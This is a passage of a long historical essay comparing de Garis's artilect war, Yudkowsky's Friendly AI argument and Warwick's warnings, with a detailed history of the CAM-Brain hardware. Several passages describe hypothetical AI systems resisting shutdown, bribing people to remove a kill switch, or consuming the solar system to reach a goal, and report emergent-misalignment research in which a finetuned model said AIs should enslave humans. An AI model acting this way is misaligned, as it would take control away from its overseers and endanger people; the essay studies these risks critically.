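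De Garis would recognize this as a Terran programme. It accepts the use of force to stop a superintelligence and resembles the ban he expected the United Nations to attempt. But Yudkowsky and Soares object because nobody knows how to make such a machine safe, whereas de Garis's Terrans want artilects never to exist. The 2025 proposal also addresses his worry about basements. The most advanced AI systems need enormous numbers of specialized chips, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than a home laboratory. His worry will apply again if the methods become cheap enough.

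In 2026 people inside the AI companies began to argue publicly about slowing down. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

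In late November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would need proof of adequate safeguards to pass each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable.

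Parts of this dispute look like what de Garis predicted. The OpenAI proposal resembles the limit on robot intelligence he described in 2001, although its limits can change. He expected the people building the machines to be the first to raise the alarm, and to be as torn as he was. He also expected rivalry between the United States and China to make stopping difficult, and Trump has said guardrails must not leave America far behind China.

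The two sides do not match de Garis's camps. Amodei and Altman run companies that are trying to build more powerful AI, so he would have to call them Cosmists, yet they are asking for restraint. Their critics in government complain about regulation and competition but do not argue that an artilect is worth more than humanity. Much of the disagreement is about how many days to wait and what to measure, and people can compromise on such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree more sharply with the companies, but they want governments to enforce a treaty and do not call for exterminating the builders.

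De Garis has kept to his forecast. *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of an interview with him, describes him as still torn between admiring and fearing artilects, and as treating current AI systems almost as intellectual companions. He had expected the first interestingly intelligent machines no earlier than 2030, followed by at least ten years of improvement. Amodei's proposed wait of two or three months makes sense only if much stronger models arrive in quick succession. If they do, the period of improvement may be too short for the artilect war that de Garis predicted.

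## War between camps or the choice of goals

In the spring of 2001, Ray Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, carried two quite different accounts of the danger from superintelligent machines. De Garis's *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, which appeared on 26 February, asked whether humanity should build such machines. The Singularity Institute's "What is Friendly AI?", which followed less than ten weeks later, asked what goals they should have and whether the motives of a machine smarter than people would depend on how people designed it.

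### The two essays

De Garis based most of his case for the danger on how capable artilects could be. He calculated that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process information about 10³⁹ times as fast as a human brain. He said much less about why artilects would harm people. He suggested that they might decide "for whatever reason" that people were inferior pests and exterminate them, which they could do easily.

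In de Garis's account, the struggle between Cosmists and Terrans decides the outcome. An engineer can build artilects or refuse to, and can warn the public or keep quiet, but de Garis did not suggest any way to make an artilect safer.

The institute published its full argument on 15 June, in Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as systems that are advanced enough to make real plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. On this view, a capable machine is dangerous if its goals leave out something people need. The outcome depends on those goals, so the engineer who chooses them has the most important job, and has to do it early. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that depended on the machine being stupid or misinformed, and assumed nobody could restrain it by force.

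Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* has a chapter on policy, whose headings put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside selective support. But he treated policy as a way of getting Friendly AI built first, whereas de Garis's main concern was the political fight itself.

### How a motive gets into a mind

Yudkowsky began with a short passage about war stories, in which he observed that people enjoy plots where two wills clash and tend to imagine AI as an enemy, an ally or a comrade. He traced those stories to social instincts that evolved for dealing with other humans, and thought the same instincts misled people who tried to predict what an AI would do.

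To show how, he asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking about it. An inexperienced AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it might ask whether the punch had some useful purpose, or politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Hitting back would be a strange idea for it to come up with on its own, since hurting the attacker repairs no damage. Humans evolved an instinct to hit back because others hesitate to attack someone who does. Yudkowsky argued that an instinct like this, with many parts that work together, does not appear in a program by accident.

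Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have goals centred on themselves, but a designed mind need not have such goals. He insisted that a machine without them would have no self-interest to give up, unlike a saint who has renounced his own. He agreed that nobody could keep a selfish superintelligence enslaved, but argued that engineers would not have to enslave a machine they had never made selfish.

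This argument offers limited comfort, because evolution also produced sympathy, which will not appear in a program by accident either. De Garis had made that point in 1990, when he wrote that human morality was merely the result of biological evolution and that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms. From the same premise, De Garis concluded that an artilect might not care about people, and Yudkowsky concluded that it need not hate them or want to rule them. Both conclusions follow, and together they describe an indifferent machine, which can still kill people if it is powerful.

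If motives do not come with intelligence, someone has to choose them. Yudkowsky distinguished between a supergoal, which the machine wants for its own sake, and subgoals, which it wants because of what they lead to. If the machine wants *A* and predicts that *B* will bring about *A*, it will also want *B*, but only while it still wants *A* and expects *B* to lead to it. In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and the machine derives all its other goals from it.

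Yudkowsky's example was self-improvement. Programmers might want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself, and they could get this by making self-improvement a separate goal with a high value. Yudkowsky thought this would be a mistake, because the AI would keep improving itself even when doing so hurt people. He thought the programmers should instead work out why they want it to improve, presumably so that it can help people more later, and give it that reason. Self-improvement would then lose its value whenever it stopped helping. Friendliness would never have to overrule the AI's other goals, because goals that work against Friendliness would not arise.

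This differs from the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots to stop them from harming people or disobeying orders. Such laws restrain a machine that may want something else, so a clever machine has a reason to look for loopholes. Yudkowsky wrote that "you've already lost" if the machine stops wanting to be Friendly, and he thought that people who piled up safeguards were preparing for problems that would come up only long after the machine had gone wrong.

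Yudkowsky argued that a machine that can rewrite itself would keep its supergoal, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. He imagined an AI that had learned that hitting back was sometimes useful and was considering whether to make it a reflex. The reflex would make the AI at most one percent faster, but the AI would then also hit back when doing so defeated its purposes, so it would reject the change. By the same reasoning, a machine that wanted people to live well would refuse to become one that did not, provided it could foresee the effect of the change.

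Two machines with different goals have no particular reason to help each other, and one that cared about people would oppose one that threatened them. "Humans against machines" therefore looks like the wrong question, because it assumes that the machines are all on one side. De Garis's question about which species should be dominant has a similar fault, because people might live well or terribly in a world run by machines, depending on the machines' goals. His Cosmists and Terrans disagree about whether to accept a risk, but neither side treats it as something engineers could reduce.

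Choosing a superintelligence's goals does not end human conflict, because people who agree that it should be good may still fight over what "good" means and who decides. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to share the will of an idealized altruistic person, not just its programmers' wishes. That is a reasonable aim, but a government that distrusted the programmers would have little reason to believe they had achieved it.

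### A machine asked for a proof

Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic describing an AI whose makers ask it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The request sounds harmless, but the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way.

The machine's goal is to settle the conjecture. More computing power makes success more likely, computers are made of matter, and the Earth is a convenient supply of it. People would try to stop the machine, and it cannot finish the proof if they switch it off, so it has a reason to act against them first. It does not dislike anyone, and it has not misunderstood the mathematics. Its makers wanted a proof and wanted to stay alive, but they gave it only the first goal.

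*Creating Friendly AI* also gives a more everyday example. A machine that controls a city's traffic, and treats congestion as bad in itself, might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. Yudkowsky stressed that it would be an ordinary traffic controller, not a fanatic, and that it would simply never have considered that running people over was bad. A rule against hitting pedestrians would deal with that case but leave countless others. He proposed giving the machine the reason for its job, which is that people want to get to places and it is good to help them. Similarly, a machine whose goal was to find a proof because mathematicians would enjoy having one could not achieve that goal by killing them.

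He was fairly hopeful that this could be done. He pointed out that the story of the solar system horrifies everyone who hears it, including the sceptic who tells it, so people must have something in their heads that recognizes the outcome as unfriendly. If engineers could build all of it into a machine, they might not need a long list of exceptions, just as a person who decides to cross the street needs no rule against paving it over or spending the rest of his life crossing it.

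De Garis would have described the same case differently. In his story, the Terrans try to kill the builders before anyone can switch the machine on. A Terran victory prevents the danger by preventing the machine, but if the Cosmists win, people's survival depends on what the artilect comes to think of them, which nobody can predict. The request for a proof plays no part in this story. In 1990 de Garis accepted that engineers would build fairly intelligent machines that remained totally obedient, but he set these aside because they did not fit his idea of an artilect.

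De Garis therefore did not account for a machine that kills people by doing what they asked. This is a serious gap, because such a disaster could happen even if the machine had no contempt for inferior species and its morals never mutated. Its builders would not have to be Cosmists, and might think of it as a very good calculator.

But Yudkowsky's analysis of goals takes for granted that someone is going to build the machine. Let *b* be the chance that someone does, and *g* the chance that, once built, it has goals that lead it to destroy humanity. The chance of that disaster is then

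*b* × *g*.

If *b* is 80% and *g* is 50%, the chance is 40%, and halving either number lowers it to 20%. In his book, de Garis had the Terrans argue that nobody could even estimate *g*, and he did not think engineers could make it reliably small. That leaves only *b* to fight over. Yudkowsky thought relinquishment was unrealistic, so he could do little about *b* and worked on *g* instead. Much of their disagreement is about whether engineers can lower *g*.

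The two numbers also affect each other, so neither man could ignore the other's half of the problem. A ban might lower *b* but raise *g* if it drove the work into secret laboratories where people rushed. Research on Friendly AI might lower *g* but also make people feel safe enough to go ahead, which would raise *b*.

### De Garis on friendly artilects

De Garis considered the question of artilects' goals in his book *The Artilect War*. He asked whether artilects could be made "human-friendly, no matter what their intelligence", but rejected the idea for machines at the human level and well beyond: "This I very much doubt, and so will the Terrans."

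De Garis had two main reasons, one of which was complexity. He estimated that a human brain has about a quadrillion connections and thought that no engineer could design anything like it, so brain builders would have to evolve their circuits, as he did. He usually did not try to understand the evolved circuits, and he considered it a strength of the method that he did not have to. He admitted that someone could tediously trace how a single circuit worked, but thought that this would not help anyone specify the behaviour of the next one.

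A correspondent suggested putting "respect for humanity" into the basic software of the earliest artilects, so that later generations would inherit it. De Garis replied that an artificial brain would have too many unanticipated interactions for anyone to control it that way. He also considered testing artilects in the factory before releasing them. He thought the Terrans would object that a machine might become vastly more intelligent during the test, when it would be too late to stop it. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on testing alone.

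His other reason was that good morals would not last, because he expected artilects to improve by experimenting on themselves. He explained the difficulty best in 1990, when he argued that any mind must have some top-level structures that nothing higher in the mind judges. If an artilect alters those structures, it has no obvious standard for deciding whether the change was an improvement. De Garis thought survival might be the only standard left, as it is in biology. This is a real problem about goals, and he published it eleven years before *Creating Friendly AI*.

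Yudkowsky's answer, that the machine would judge the change by its old goals, works for a machine that chooses its changes deliberately and can foresee their effects, but not for one that makes random changes to circuits it does not understand. De Garis expected that even the artilects would not understand themselves. That is open to doubt, because a machine that cared about its goals would have a strong reason to avoid a method of self-improvement that might destroy them.

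De Garis argued less convincingly that smart enough artilects could undo their human programming "if they choose to". He did not explain why they would. Their programming includes their goals, so a wish to be rid of it would itself need a cause. De Garis seems to have been picturing a person who grows up and rejects his parents' rules, the sort of assumption drawn from human behavior that Yudkowsky was complaining about.

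Yudkowsky also prepared a reply to people who said that evolution was the only way to build an AI. He wrote that he did not plan to use evolution, but that even an evolved AI would not be selfish in the human way unless its breeders recreated the pressures that made humans selfish. If they selected AIs for their test scores, they would more likely get one whose highest goal was to solve the problem in front of it. He meant this to be reassuring, but a machine with that goal would take apart the solar system to get a proof. De Garis was right that an evolved machine could be deadly, though there was a better reason to think so than the one he gave.

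In 2012 de Garis attacked the Singularity Institute directly. According to 33rd Square, he called the idea of machines that stay friendly through every change they make to themselves "ridiculous" and "intellectually contemptible", since it required people to anticipate the motives of a mind trillions of trillions of times more capable than theirs. This overstates what Friendly AI required. Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to foresee a machine's every decision, and he wanted it to be able to correct their mistakes about morality. Programmers would still have to design it well enough at the start that it would want to make those corrections, which is hard but doesn't require predicting everything it would later think.

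De Garis also argued in 2012 that cosmic rays would damage an artilect's tiny circuits and change its goals. Yudkowsky had already discussed radiation flipping a bit in a computer, and had argued that a Friendly AI would want to help build safeguards against such accidents. Engineers also know how to detect and correct flipped bits, so this is a poor reason to give up on choosing an artilect's goals.

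De Garis's political argument was odder. According to 33rd Square, he thought Terran politicians would outlaw artilects whatever the institute told them, so funding the institute was pointless. That follows only if the ban is certain to work, and in his own book he expected a ban to fail. If it failed and someone built an artilect, the artilect's goals would matter more than anything else. 33rd Square identified part of the problem. It called this by far the weakest of his arguments and said it would be foolish not to try to make artilects friendly, even if the attempt failed.

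De Garis left out the possibility of reducing the risk without eliminating it. His Terrans accept no risk at all, so any remaining doubt about an artilect is enough for them to oppose building it. But if research could bring *g* down from 50% to 5%, the chance of the disaster would fall by nine tenths, even without a guarantee. De Garis gave good reasons to think that nobody could reach zero, but he did not show that the work was useless. In 2008, he asked philosophers to found a field of "artilect ethics" and gave the rights of artilects relative to humans as an example topic, but he did not ask them to work out what artilects should value.

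### Warwick's missing motive

Warwick paid less attention to what machines would want. Interviewed by Christopher in *Kevin Warwick*, he repeated his argument from human dominance and said that something more intelligent and more powerful would most likely be "in the driving seat". Donaldson objected in his review of Warwick's book that a machine would also have to want control, and the argument shows only that it could take control.

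The argument can be repaired. People have displaced other species mostly because they wanted farmland and timber, not because they set out to dominate them. A machine with almost any ambitious goal will need energy and materials, so it may come into conflict with people even if it does not aim to rule them. The important question is then whether its goals include people's welfare.

In *March of the Machines*, Warwick did suggest how machines might acquire a motive. He argued that they could start out with no intention of taking over, but that those that changed themselves toward a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being switched off. This is an argument from natural selection, and it avoids the mistake of treating ambition as part of intelligence. De Garis made a similar assumption when readers asked why people could not simply use a kill switch. He answered that an artilect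 with a survival instinct might bribe someone to remove the switch, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

Neither de Garis's warning nor Warwick's needed machines to have a survival instinct. Yudkowsky imagined someone who hates a traffic-control AI and pulls out a gigabyte of its memory, when it needs at least 512 to do its job. He wanted to show that the AI would not take this as a personal attack. But losing memory would still make it worse at preventing congestion, so it would have a reason to stop the next person who tried. Warwick's warning that people could lose the ability to switch machines off therefore holds even if machines never acquire a will to survive.

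The more lurid versions of Warwick's warning are less convincing. The Independent reported him as predicting an intelligent "life form" that could begin to take over the planet by the end of the twenty-first century and might have a killer instinct like the Terminator's. His own story of machines working castrated labourers to death has the machines behave like human slaveholders, although machines that powerful would have little use for human labour. Yudkowsky joked that an AI might try to exterminate humanity but would never make a speech about how people had become obsolete like the dinosaurs. Warwick had made a similar comparison between people and dinosaurs, though there is no sign that Yudkowsky was thinking of him.

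Warwick also left the machines' goals alone, proposing instead to upgrade people into cyborgs. BCS Edinburgh (2001), a branch of the British Computer Society, presented the upgrade in a notice for one of his talks as a way for humans to stay in control of machines "no matter how intelligent they are". The complaint that the two men neglected goals therefore fits Warwick fairly well, but de Garis had thought about the problem and given up on it.

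### Machines that nobody designs in detail

De Garis expected engineers to produce intelligence by a process whose results they would not understand. He was closer to the truth on this than Yudkowsky was in 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* includes a diagram in which an AI's subgoals branch off from Friendliness, a structure that programmers were supposed to build. Companies instead train today's leading systems with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, a little at a time, until its output scores better. The algorithm calculates which way to move each number, whereas de Garis made random changes and kept the good ones. But in both cases people score the behaviour and do not write the mechanism that produces it, so nobody can find a line in the network that states its highest goal.

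In 2025, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. The added training covered only code, but it also changed the model's apparent attitude to people, which is uncomfortably close to what de Garis had feared for an artilect's "moral circuits".

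The same researchers trained a model on flawed code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and that model did not turn hostile. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the intentions of whoever supplied it, and researchers could investigate that.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside models that had gone wrong in this way and found a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic character. Strengthening it made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. They could also restore good behaviour by training a model on a few hundred harmless examples.

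These findings support de Garis's claim that nobody can guarantee the goals of a machine produced in this way, but they count against his claim that studying such a machine is of little use for controlling it. The researchers understood only a small part of the network, yet that was enough to predict and change what the model did. But they were working with models that people could safely test and retrain. In his book de Garis accepted that early artilects would be reasonably predictable. His doubts were about machines far beyond human intelligence, which these experiments did not study. The findings make his war more likely only in that they give people who want to stop such machines a better reason to do so.

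Yudkowsky has since moved a long way towards de Garis's premise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that companies grow their AI systems without understanding them, so they expect a superintelligence made by current methods to have goals that nobody chose. They now put *g* close to one, so they want governments to lower *b*. Unlike de Garis, they still think that people might eventually learn to build such a machine safely.

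## What the brain machines and implants achieved

De Garis and Warwick warned the public as engineers who were building early versions of the machines they feared, so people could reasonably judge them by what they built. De Garis's hardware evolved small circuits that did simple jobs, but there is no record that he joined thousands of them into a working brain. Warwick's implants did several of the things he had promised, though his forecast of human-level machines by about 2007 failed. These disappointments may have lost them listeners later, but they cannot explain the mockery on the Extropians list, because most of it came while de Garis's laboratory was still open and before Warwick's main experiment.

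### Growing and evolving a circuit

De Garis called his project CAM-Brain, where CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each tick of a clock, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* describes a first version on a flat grid, where trails of cells grew to form the axons and dendrites, the output and input fibres, of simulated neurons. De Garis had to write 11,000 rules by hand to cover the ways trails could collide, and he expected a three-dimensional version to need about 150,000. That was too many to build into a chip, so his team at ATR, the laboratory in Kyoto, switched to a much simpler model.

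De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, explained the simpler model. Michael Korkin ran Genobyte, which built the machine. Each module of the brain is a cube with 24 cells along each side, or 13,824 cells in all. One cell in every block of twelve can hold a neuron, so a module has room for 1,152 neurons. The machine produces a module in four steps:

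1. It places some neurons in the cube and gives every cell six bits of growth instructions. The neurons send out growth signals. A blank cell that receives one becomes part of an axon or a dendrite and passes the signal on in the directions that its own six bits allow, until branches fill the cube.
2. It feeds streams of ones and zeros into the finished circuit. Each neuron adds or subtracts the ones that reach it, and fires when its count passes a threshold.
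3. It compares the output with the output the experimenter wanted and gives the circuit a score.
4. It keeps the best of up to 100 competing circuits, recombines and randomly alters their instructions, and grows the next generation.

The string of instructions that evolves in this way is 91,008 bits long. The paper and the plainer account in *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) together explain every bit. Each cell needs six growth bits. Each possible neuron needs seven more. One sets whether the neuron exists, and the other six set whether a signal arriving at each of its faces adds to the count or subtracts from it.

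13,824 × 6 + 1,152 × 7 = 91,008

The speed of the new machine was de Garis and Korkin's main engineering achievement. Evolving one module could take 60,000 trials of 1,000 ticks each, or about 829 billion cell updates. The team's previous machine, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, needed 69 minutes for this, so 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days of continuous running. The new machine had 72 reprogrammable chips and updated up to 152 billion cells a second. At that rate, it could evolve one module in under six seconds.

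Evolution produced only the modules. People had to decide what each one should do and how to connect them. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of human thought to specify each of 64,000 modules, which comes to 32,000 hours. At six seconds each, the machine would have evolved all of them in about 107 hours, so the human design work remained the larger obstacle.

A full-sized brain would also have run slowly. The machine held one module in its chips at a time and went through the others in turn. De Garis and colleagues wrote that controlling a robot takes 50 to 100 ticks per module, 10 to 20 times a second, so each module needs at least 500 ticks a second. With the 32,768 modules they were planning in 1998, each would have got at most

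152 billion ÷ (13,824 × 32,768) ≈ 336 ticks a second.

With the later plan's 64,000 modules and slightly lower stated speed, the figure drops to about 147. The papers describe both brains as fast enough to control a robot in real time, but by the team's own standard the limit was about 22,000 modules. The 10,000-module brain that de Garis planned in 1997 would have met that standard.

### What the modules could do

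Most of the published modules ran only in software simulations of the machine. The team began with exclusive-or, a function whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and said that failing at it would have cast doubt on the whole approach. After about 20 generations, the best circuit scored 240 out of 256. It lost 15 of the other 16 points only because signals took a few ticks to cross the cube. Another circuit stayed silent for 30 ticks, fired for 20 and fell silent for another 20, matching its target perfectly. A third took a constant input and output half its value.

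The team was proudest of a detector for moving lines. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize partly for finding cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines at particular angles. De Garis and colleagues evolved a module that looked at a grid of 144 inputs. Over 90 ticks, it fired 35 more times when a horizontal line moved down the grid than when the same number of inputs fired at random. This is a respectable result for a process that nobody guided in detail, but calling the module a Hubel-Wiesel detector was generous. The team did not report testing it on lines at other angles or moving the other way, which would have shown whether it resembled the cells in the cat.

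The modules also worked only for short periods. When de Garis and Korkin had one follow an arbitrary curve, it did so fairly well for a limited time and then drifted away. They proposed using several modules in turn to produce longer behaviour, which meant people would have to specify and connect even more modules. Goertzel, who called the machine a huge boon to AI research, saw a more basic limit in the need for the experimenter to state exactly which outputs the circuit should give for which inputs. That is easy for a timer, but nobody can write down the correct outputs for getting along with another person.

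In *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)*, de Garis, Buller, de Penning and colleagues (2001) presented some of the first experiments on the real hardware. They wrote that individual modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from many of them. De Garis had promised a billion neurons by 2001, but his team was still testing individual modules that year.

### From Kyoto to Xiamen

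De Garis usually announced the next stage before he had reached the previous one. ATR signed the contract for the machine on Christmas Eve 1996, and Eugene Leitl (1997) passed the news on to the Extropians in *FYI:COMP:de Garis*. A year later Broderick checked de Garis's website to see whether he was on schedule, and copied out the new dates in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*. In December 1998 de Garis and colleagues conceded that the brain would have at most 40 million neurons in 1999, but added that a billion was "still reachable if we really want".

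| When de Garis wrote | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | The full machine by the end of 1997 | Genobyte delivered it in May 1999 |
| December 1997 | A 10,000-module brain and a robot kitten by 1999 | In February 2000 he had no experience of joining many modules |
| December 1997 | A billion neurons by 2001 | Later plans were for 40 million, then 75 million |
| 2000 | The kitten running around the laboratory in about two years | His laboratory went bankrupt in June 2001 |
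| October 2008 | Tens of thousands of modules by the end of 2011 | He retired in 2010 |

The robot kitten was to be the public test of the brain. Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, quoted de Garis as saying that he would have succeeded if it could keep an average person amused for half an hour. Any visitor could have applied this modest standard, but the project ended before the kitten had an evolved brain.

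De Garis left ATR in February 2000 for Starlab, the private laboratory in Brussels, which bought a machine for about half a million dollars. In an account that Broderick passed on in 2002, de Garis wrote that Starlab's chief executive never paid the full price, and that the hardware designer, who had access to the machine over the Internet, eventually switched it off. In the summer of 2001 de Garis expected a loan to settle the debt, but the laboratory went bankrupt. He had seen the machine run for a total of about a month. Four had been built, and he supposed that three were sitting unused in Japan and Europe. This is only de Garis's side of a bitter quarrel. If it is roughly right, the project ran out of money before anyone had found out whether the method could produce a brain.

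De Garis started again at Utah State University on 10 September 2001. KurzweilAI's *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001) quotes him as promising a second-generation machine and then a new one every five years. The last major paper on the old machine, *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis and Korkin, 2002), appeared in January 2002 with the 75-million-neuron brain still in its title. By August he was looking for money for the new machine and had turned to quantum computing. He said his group no longer spoke of evolving networks, because a quantum computer could test every possible string of instructions at once.

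That was too hopeful. A quantum computer can process all the strings together, but measuring it gives only one result, and the best general method of quantum search cuts the number of steps to roughly its square root. For the strings his old machine evolved, this would reduce 2⁹¹⁰⁰⁸ trials to about 2⁴⁵⁵⁰⁴, which is still far too many to run.

At Xiamen University in 2008, de Garis went back to evolving modules one at a time. He first announced a grant of 3 million RMB, but *The China-Brain Project*, which he wrote with Zhou and other colleagues, put the project at 10.5 million RMB, with about 20 people and between 10,000 and 50,000 modules. The team had evolved a network to recognize a particular person's face from three photographs of that person and six of other people. It also responded strongly to new photographs of the same person, but they did not report its response to new photographs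 of anyone else, so it is hard to tell how well it distinguished one face from another. Shoe detectors and face detectors each rejected images of the other category about 95% of the time.

The team had originally meant evolved modules to control the robot's movements too, but decided to use the software that came with the robot, a two-legged model called NAO that sold to the public for about $20,000. They had not yet connected even a dozen modules, and planned to do so after writing the necessary program that November. De Garis retired in 2010, a year before the grant was due to end, and by 2012 Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* called him the laboratory's former director. There is no sign that the brain ever reached the planned size.

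After seventeen years and four laboratories, only the first part of de Garis's claim had held up. Artificial evolution can configure chips in seconds to do small, useful tasks. Other researchers took up evolvable hardware, and Bostrom later cited work from the field. The second part of the claim was that people could connect tens of thousands of such circuits into something like a brain, and this was still a plan.

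### Warwick's robots and implants

When Warwick published his warning in 1997, his laboratory evidence was small wheeled robots. They sensed obstacles with ultrasound and learned by trial and error to move around a pen without bumping into things. Nobody had programmed this behaviour step by step. In a related experiment, a robot at Reading that had learned to do this used the Internet to pass what it had learned to a robot in New York State.

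Warwick's robots were poor evidence for his forecast of human-level machine intelligence within ten years. A robot that chooses how to turn two wheels has very little to learn, whereas the wasp to which he compared them can fly, hunt and find its way home. The robots also did not show how to get from there to a cat or a human in that time. De Garis's experience suggests that adding neurons would not have been enough. When the ten years ran out in 2007, no machine was close to general human intelligence.

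Warwick's 2002 implant could provide evidence about joining people to machines because, unlike his 1998 chip, it was connected to his nerves. On 14 March 2002, surgeons in Oxford inserted an array of 100 tiny electrodes into his left arm's median nerve, which carries signals to and from the hand. The array stayed there for 96 days. Warwick and his colleagues published the results in the *Archives of Neurology* in 2003. He learned to recognize small pulses of current in the nerve, and he used his own nerve signals to work an artificial hand, while pulses from its sensors let him feel how firmly it was gripping. The surgeons removed the array when its external wiring began to fail, and later tests found no lasting damage to his hand.

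Warwick's implant experiment produced a real result, although its only subject was Warwick himself, a healthy volunteer and the paper's lead author. It showed that the implanted array could carry signals in both directions for three months without obvious harm, which matters to people who have lost a limb or are paralysed. With this and the robot hand he controlled across the Atlantic, Warwick had done a good part of what he had promised, though he had not transmitted emotions or relieved pain.

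But the experiment did little to show that becoming cyborgs would help people keep up with superior machines. The implant carried signals for touch, grip and distance. None of these made Warwick more intelligent, and an implant in an arm nerve was unlikely to do so. If machines were going to outthink people, controlling a second hand in another country would not prevent it.

### Whether the failures explain the dismissals

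Yudkowsky first mocked de Garis in 1999, the year the first machine reached Kyoto. He mocked him again in June 2000, when Starlab had probably not yet received its machine. In January 2001, five months before Starlab's bankruptcy, Sandberg called the warnings irritating but described de Garis's research as very nice in the same post. The hostile comments on Warwick also fit the explanation poorly. Finney's came in October 1999, and Sandberg's and More's came in May 2001, ten months before Warwick's operation in Oxford.

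Some of de Garis's failures were visible before the laboratory closed. By the start of 1999, his machine was more than a year late and he had cut the planned number of neurons from a billion to 40 million. Anyone who checked his website, as Broderick did, could already have lost patience with him. Yet none of the known dismissals of the artilect war mentions a missed deadline.

Members did doubt his method. De Garis reported on his website in 1996 that the general reaction was to "wait and see", with some scepticism about the size of the numbers. The most detailed doubts came in January 2000, in the thread where Yudkowsky predicted a very large earthworm. Leitl called the simulated neurons "Potyemkin's villages", meaning that there was little behind the façade, and wrote that size alone was not enough. In another post he pointed out that the machine worked through its neurons largely in sequence,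 so it would be no faster than biology. The machine's rate of 336 ticks a second supports this, since a fast biological neuron can fire a few hundred times a second. However, when another member corrected him on how the chips stored the neurons, Leitl admitted that he had only browsed de Garis's papers, a year or two before.

Someone posting under the name Ramez Naam identified the weakest point in de Garis's plan, which was how the modules would be connected. The poster had found almost nothing about this on de Garis's website and so did not share his confidence that the team would work it out. Twelve days later, a member forwarded to the list an email in which de Garis called this his biggest challenge and said he expected it to give him headaches. He promised to post progress reports as he learned more.

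The sceptics were mostly right about the hardware. Large networks of simulated neurons eventually succeeded through gradient training, which calculates each adjustment, rather than evolution. De Garis's evolutionary method had only one score per circuit to guide its changes to the circuit's 91,008 bits. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network that persuaded many researchers to switch to gradient-trained networks for recognizing images. It had about 650,000 neurons, less than a hundredth of the number in de Garis's planned brain. De Garis was right that networks far larger than those of the 1990s would transform AI, but wrong about how people would train them.

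The sceptics were right about de Garis's hardware, but that gave them no reason to reject his warning, because his forecast did not depend on his own machine. If the machine was no more intelligent than an earthworm, that showed only that the danger would not come from his work in Kyoto or Brussels.

Warwick's main experiment, the 2002 implant, succeeded, which allows a rough test of whether members sidelined the two men for lack of results. If that were the reason, the success should have won Warwick a better hearing. Paatsch did defend him on the list in 2003, but there is no sign that the implant led anyone to reconsider his argument about machine intelligence. It is hard to see why it should have, since controlling a robot hand has no bearing on whether machines will come to dominate people.

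The Singularity Institute is a better comparison. It was founded to build an AI but had not built one by 2002, when Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to try. His five-year forecast of 1998 depended on a Manhattan Project that nobody gave him, so nobody could test it. Bostrom never set out to build an AI. The community still took both men seriously as thinkers about the danger, so it did not require people who gave warnings to have working machines.

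A defender of the explanation could reply that failing in public harms a person more than never trying. That is probably true, but it applies more to Warwick, who used his robots to support the dates he predicted, than to de Garis.

The failures are more plausible as a reason for the later silence. Most discussions of de Garis on the list had started with news or a broadcast about his machine, and after 2002 he had no machine to report on. He also lost the standing of someone who might soon have an artificial brain to show. Still, not everyone connected to the community gave up on him. Around the time Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research, he co-authored the China-Brain report and helped lead the team meant to teach the robot to use language.

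## Whom the published work cited, and how other warners fared

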